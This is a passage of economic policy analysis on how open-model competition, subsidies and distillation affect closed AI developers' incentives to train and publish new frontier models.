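In a hypothetical market without open competitors, a developer already earns good profits and has little to gain from training a better model. If an open model is six months behind, the developer must improve its own model or lose most of its income. If the lag falls to four months, a new model does not earn enough to justify training it before open models catch up. The profits in this example are made up, but the lags are within the range of current estimates. A subsidy that brought open models closer to the frontier could therefore encourage more training at first and discourage it later.

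*State of AI* suggests that developers of the best closed models can keep some of their income even after open models improve, because customers with valuable work are not very sensitive to price. The growing share of open models on OpenRouter suggests this protection may be weakening.

Developers of open models would also suffer if closed developers trained fewer models. The House chairs say that much of China's apparent progress relies on capabilities extracted from American models by distillation. If they are right, fewer new closed models would leave Chinese developers with less to copy.

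Competition between hosts makes it harder for open developers to pay for their next model. The newer Chinese licences and Alibaba's decision to keep some models private may be responses to this pressure. A government could pay part of the training cost. Delaying publication to give defenders time would also help a subsidised developer recover its costs, but customers would wait longer for lower prices.
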